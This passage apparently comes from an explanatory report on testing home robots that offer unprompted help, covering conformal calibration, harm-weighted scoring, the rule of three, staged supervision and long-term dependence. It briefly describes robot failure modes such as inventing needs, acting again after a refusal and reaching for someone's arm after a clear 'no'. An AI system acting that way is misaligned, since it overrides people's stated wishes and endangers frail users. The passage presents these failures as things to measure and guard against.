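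In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and chose the right plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it depends on the written description of the scene being correct, people answering truthfully, and new situations coming from the same mix as the examples. Each of these conditions can fail in a home, for example when people say yes out of politeness.

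For a test of unprompted actions, the error rate among actions taken without asking is more important than the overall success rate. If a robot succeeds in 85% of trials and asks in 67%, all of its failures (15% of trials) could fall in the 33% where it did not ask. It would then be wrong in up to 45% of the trials where it acted without asking.

KnowNo starts from an instruction, so it never has to decide whether anyone wants anything. A designer could add "wait" as an option, but a robot that always waited, and so never helped, would then meet an 85% or even a 99% target, because waiting was the right choice at 99.7% of the moments in the base-rate example. The guarantee is an average over all situations, and *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes research that seeks guarantees for separate groups as well. A home robot needs separate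 calibration for moments when people want nothing and for each kind of help. That takes many examples. Collecting 400 cases of something that happens once a week would take almost eight years in one home, so designers would have to stage most of them or combine data from many households.

Later work relaxes some of KnowNo's assumptions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) applies similar methods to intentions that the robot infers from the person, and limits the risk from choosing a wrong action. This is closer to what unprompted help requires, because the harm from an error depends on which action the robot takes.

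*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) also drops the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. The system predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model judges which ones match the request. If one kind of result remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement. Without calibration, the vision-language model was overconfident, especially when the request was ambiguous or the robot could not do the task. The researchers also counted unnecessary requests for help as errors, as any home test should.

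A guarantee can stop holding when the robot changes. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their system after it has learned from people's corrections, because the learning changes how it moves. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems with many interacting agents, where an update can alter the data that the guarantee depends on. In a home, the person's behavior can change too. Someone who learns that the robot clears away cups may start leaving them out as a request. A tester should recalibrate after every software update and every few weeks in between, using data from homes where the robot is active.

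### Scoring each kind of action separately

An overall success rate can make a dangerous robot look as good as a safe one. Suppose two robots each fetch 90 objects and take someone's arm 10 times in a month, and people want 90 of each robot's 100 actions. The first robot's ten mistakes are all fetching unwanted objects. The second robot fetches five unwanted objects and takes someone's arm five times when the person doesn't want it to. With the earlier values for benefit and harm, the first robot scores 880 and the second 390.

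Weighting by harm separates the two robots, but the second still gets a good score of 390 because its 85 welcome objects outweigh its five unwanted grips. Its score for taking people's arms is −450. Each kind of action should therefore have to pass separately, and a robot that fails the test for taking arms should lose permission to do so, however well it fetches glasses. Missed needs should also be weighted, since failing to notice a fall is much worse than failing to notice an empty glass.

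Testers should also record why the robot went wrong. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate a phone, sorts failures of unprompted help into four types. In "false passivity", the assistant does nothing when it should act, such as not looking up the weather for a grandmother who checks it every morning. In "unwarranted intervention", it invents a need. For example, one assistant opened a shopping app without asking. The other types are acting again after a refusal and getting lost in the phone's menus.

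The same types of error apply to a home robot, with botched movements in place of menu errors. Each type needs a different fix. A robot that misses needs may have too high a threshold for acting, but one that keeps reaching for an arm after a clear "no" is ignoring an answer it already has. That should fail the robot on the whole test, however well it does elsewhere. Yang and colleagues note that inferring a need is different from having permission to act.

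A published result should include the robot's thresholds and the examples used to calibrate it. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends this for robots that stop or ask for help when uncertain, because both strongly affect how often they do so. The same applies to robots that offer unprompted help, since a manufacturer could halve false interventions by raising a threshold but cause the robot to miss far more needs.

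### Rare injuries and the rule of three

A robot that has steadied people hundreds of times without injuring anyone may still pose a significant risk. If each trial has probability r of causing an injury, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So if nobody is hurt in n trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the injury rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

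If no injuries occur in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the injury rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. That rate may still be too high, because someone whom the robot steadies ten times a day would be injured every 100 days on average. A single injury in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

The rule also gives the number of trials needed to justify a high action threshold. To support the claim that people want at least 99% of the grips a robot makes without asking, a tester needs about 300 such grips in a row that people wanted. In long uneventful recordings, ten hours without a false trigger support a rate below 0.3 an hour, which would still allow almost five false triggers in a 16-hour day.

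The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 3,000 trials with ten volunteers gives much weaker evidence than running one trial with each of 3,000 people. Suppose one person in 20 has bones so fragile that the robot's grip would break them. A random group of ten volunteers would have about a 60% chance of including no such person, however many trials each volunteer did. The count should also restart after a major change to the robot's software or gripper.

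Testers can use dummies with force sensors for early trials. Few teams could run thousands of trials with frail people, and it would be wrong to expose these people to an untested grip. In trials with people, testers can count near misses, such as a grip above the planned force or an arm that passes too close to a face. Near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them reveals a problem sooner. But a robot with few near misses could still injure someone in a way nobody thought to measure.

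### From a hidden operator to a home without supervision

Each stage of testing should answer a question that would be too dangerous or expensive to leave until the next.

| Stage | Who decides and who can stop it | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | A person controls the robot | What help people want, and how often cues occur without a need |
| Silent trial at home | The software records what it would do, but nothing moves | False triggers over weeks of ordinary life |
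| Approved movements | The robot proposes each movement and a person allows or blocks it | Whether its proposals are safe and timely |
| Supervised laboratory | The robot acts, and someone beside it can stop it | How people react, and how often there are near misses |
| Supervised home | The robot acts, with a supervisor present at first and later on call | Effects of clutter, visitors, pets and habits |
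| Unsupervised home | The robot acts, and the person can stop it | Long-term benefits and harms |

The hidden-operator test comes first because it separates what people want from what the software can detect. The silent trial is the easiest way to record long uneventful periods, but the robot does nothing for people to react to, so the trial has the same weakness as the offline tests described earlier.

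In a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, 18 participants sat on a sofa in a mock apartment and worked with TIAGo, a wheeled one-armed robot, on tasks such as packing a gift box. The robot chose its own actions, but an experimenter had to approve each physical action on a laptop and could block any that would take the robot somewhere unsafe. Participants could get up to do a step only while the robot was standing still on the other side of the coffee table.

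These precautions suit an early trial, but they limit what testers can learn from it. The experimenter approved movements for safety, but a safe action can still be unwanted, so a tester should log blocked movements separately from the person's own refusals. People who have agreed not to walk past a moving robot cannot show whether it would get in their way. Because approval takes time, the method cannot test a robot that catches falls. Such a robot needs to be tested first with dummies and then with healthy volunteers in safety harnesses.

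Approvers may also stop paying attention after a long run of safe proposals. To check for this, testers can occasionally show them a clearly unsafe proposal while the robot's motors are locked. If an approver approves it, their earlier approvals are weak evidence of safety.

A robot can be at different stages for different actions. For example, it might fetch glasses unsupervised while a person still approves every movement it makes towards someone's body. Testers should set the pass mark for each stage beforehand, because a team that has spent a year on a robot will be tempted to find its results good enough. After a major update, the robot should repeat at least the silent trial and the paired scenes.

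### Measuring effects over months

Some harms appear only after people have built their routines around a robot. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people feel in control and able to act on their own wishes around robots. Most of the evaluations were short laboratory tests of a single task. Evidence on wider effects came mainly from interviews, in which people worried that assistance could contribute to physical or cognitive decline and make them more dependent.

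The review also found that, in research on other computer systems, assistance made people feel more in control only up to a point, after which more assistance was counterproductive. In one robot experiment, people felt they had to follow a path that the robot had only predicted for them, although nobody had told them to. A long trial should therefore ask people whether they feel pushed and whether the help was useful.

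The easiest long-term measure is how often people override the robot by stopping it, refusing its help or undoing its work. But overrides may fall either because the robot has learned what the person wants or because the person has given up correcting it. Testers can distinguish these by picking a few of the robot's actions at random each week and asking the person whether they wanted them. If overrides fall while the share of wanted actions stays the same, the person is probably tolerating mistakes. Facial reactions cannot replace these questions because they proved an unreliable sign of error in the coffee trial.

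Testers should also record when people switch the robot off, confine it to one room or withdraw a standing permission, and ask why. Someone may switch it off at night because of the noise, or for good because it embarrassed them in front of a visitor. The results should also include people who leave the trial. If 20 households start and the eight most irritated drop out, testers can learn little from the satisfaction of the remaining 12 about how the robot would suit the next 20.

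To detect lost skills, an occupational therapist could assess what people can do without the robot's help, before it arrives and every few months afterwards. The nine levels of assistance in the PASS manual would suit this. The test also needs a comparison group without a robot, because many older people will need more help after a year anyway. If people with a robot decline faster than the comparison group, the robot may be doing too much for them, while a slower decline may mean that its help has kept them active.

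To help assess whether a person has become dependent on the robot, testers could arrange occasional days without it, with a caregiver nearby, and record which tasks the person does, postpones or can no longer manage. Someone who always relied on help to reach a high shelf hasn't become more dependent if they still need it. But someone who used to get their own water and now waits thirsty for the robot to return has, even though testers may have counted every glass it brought as wanted help.
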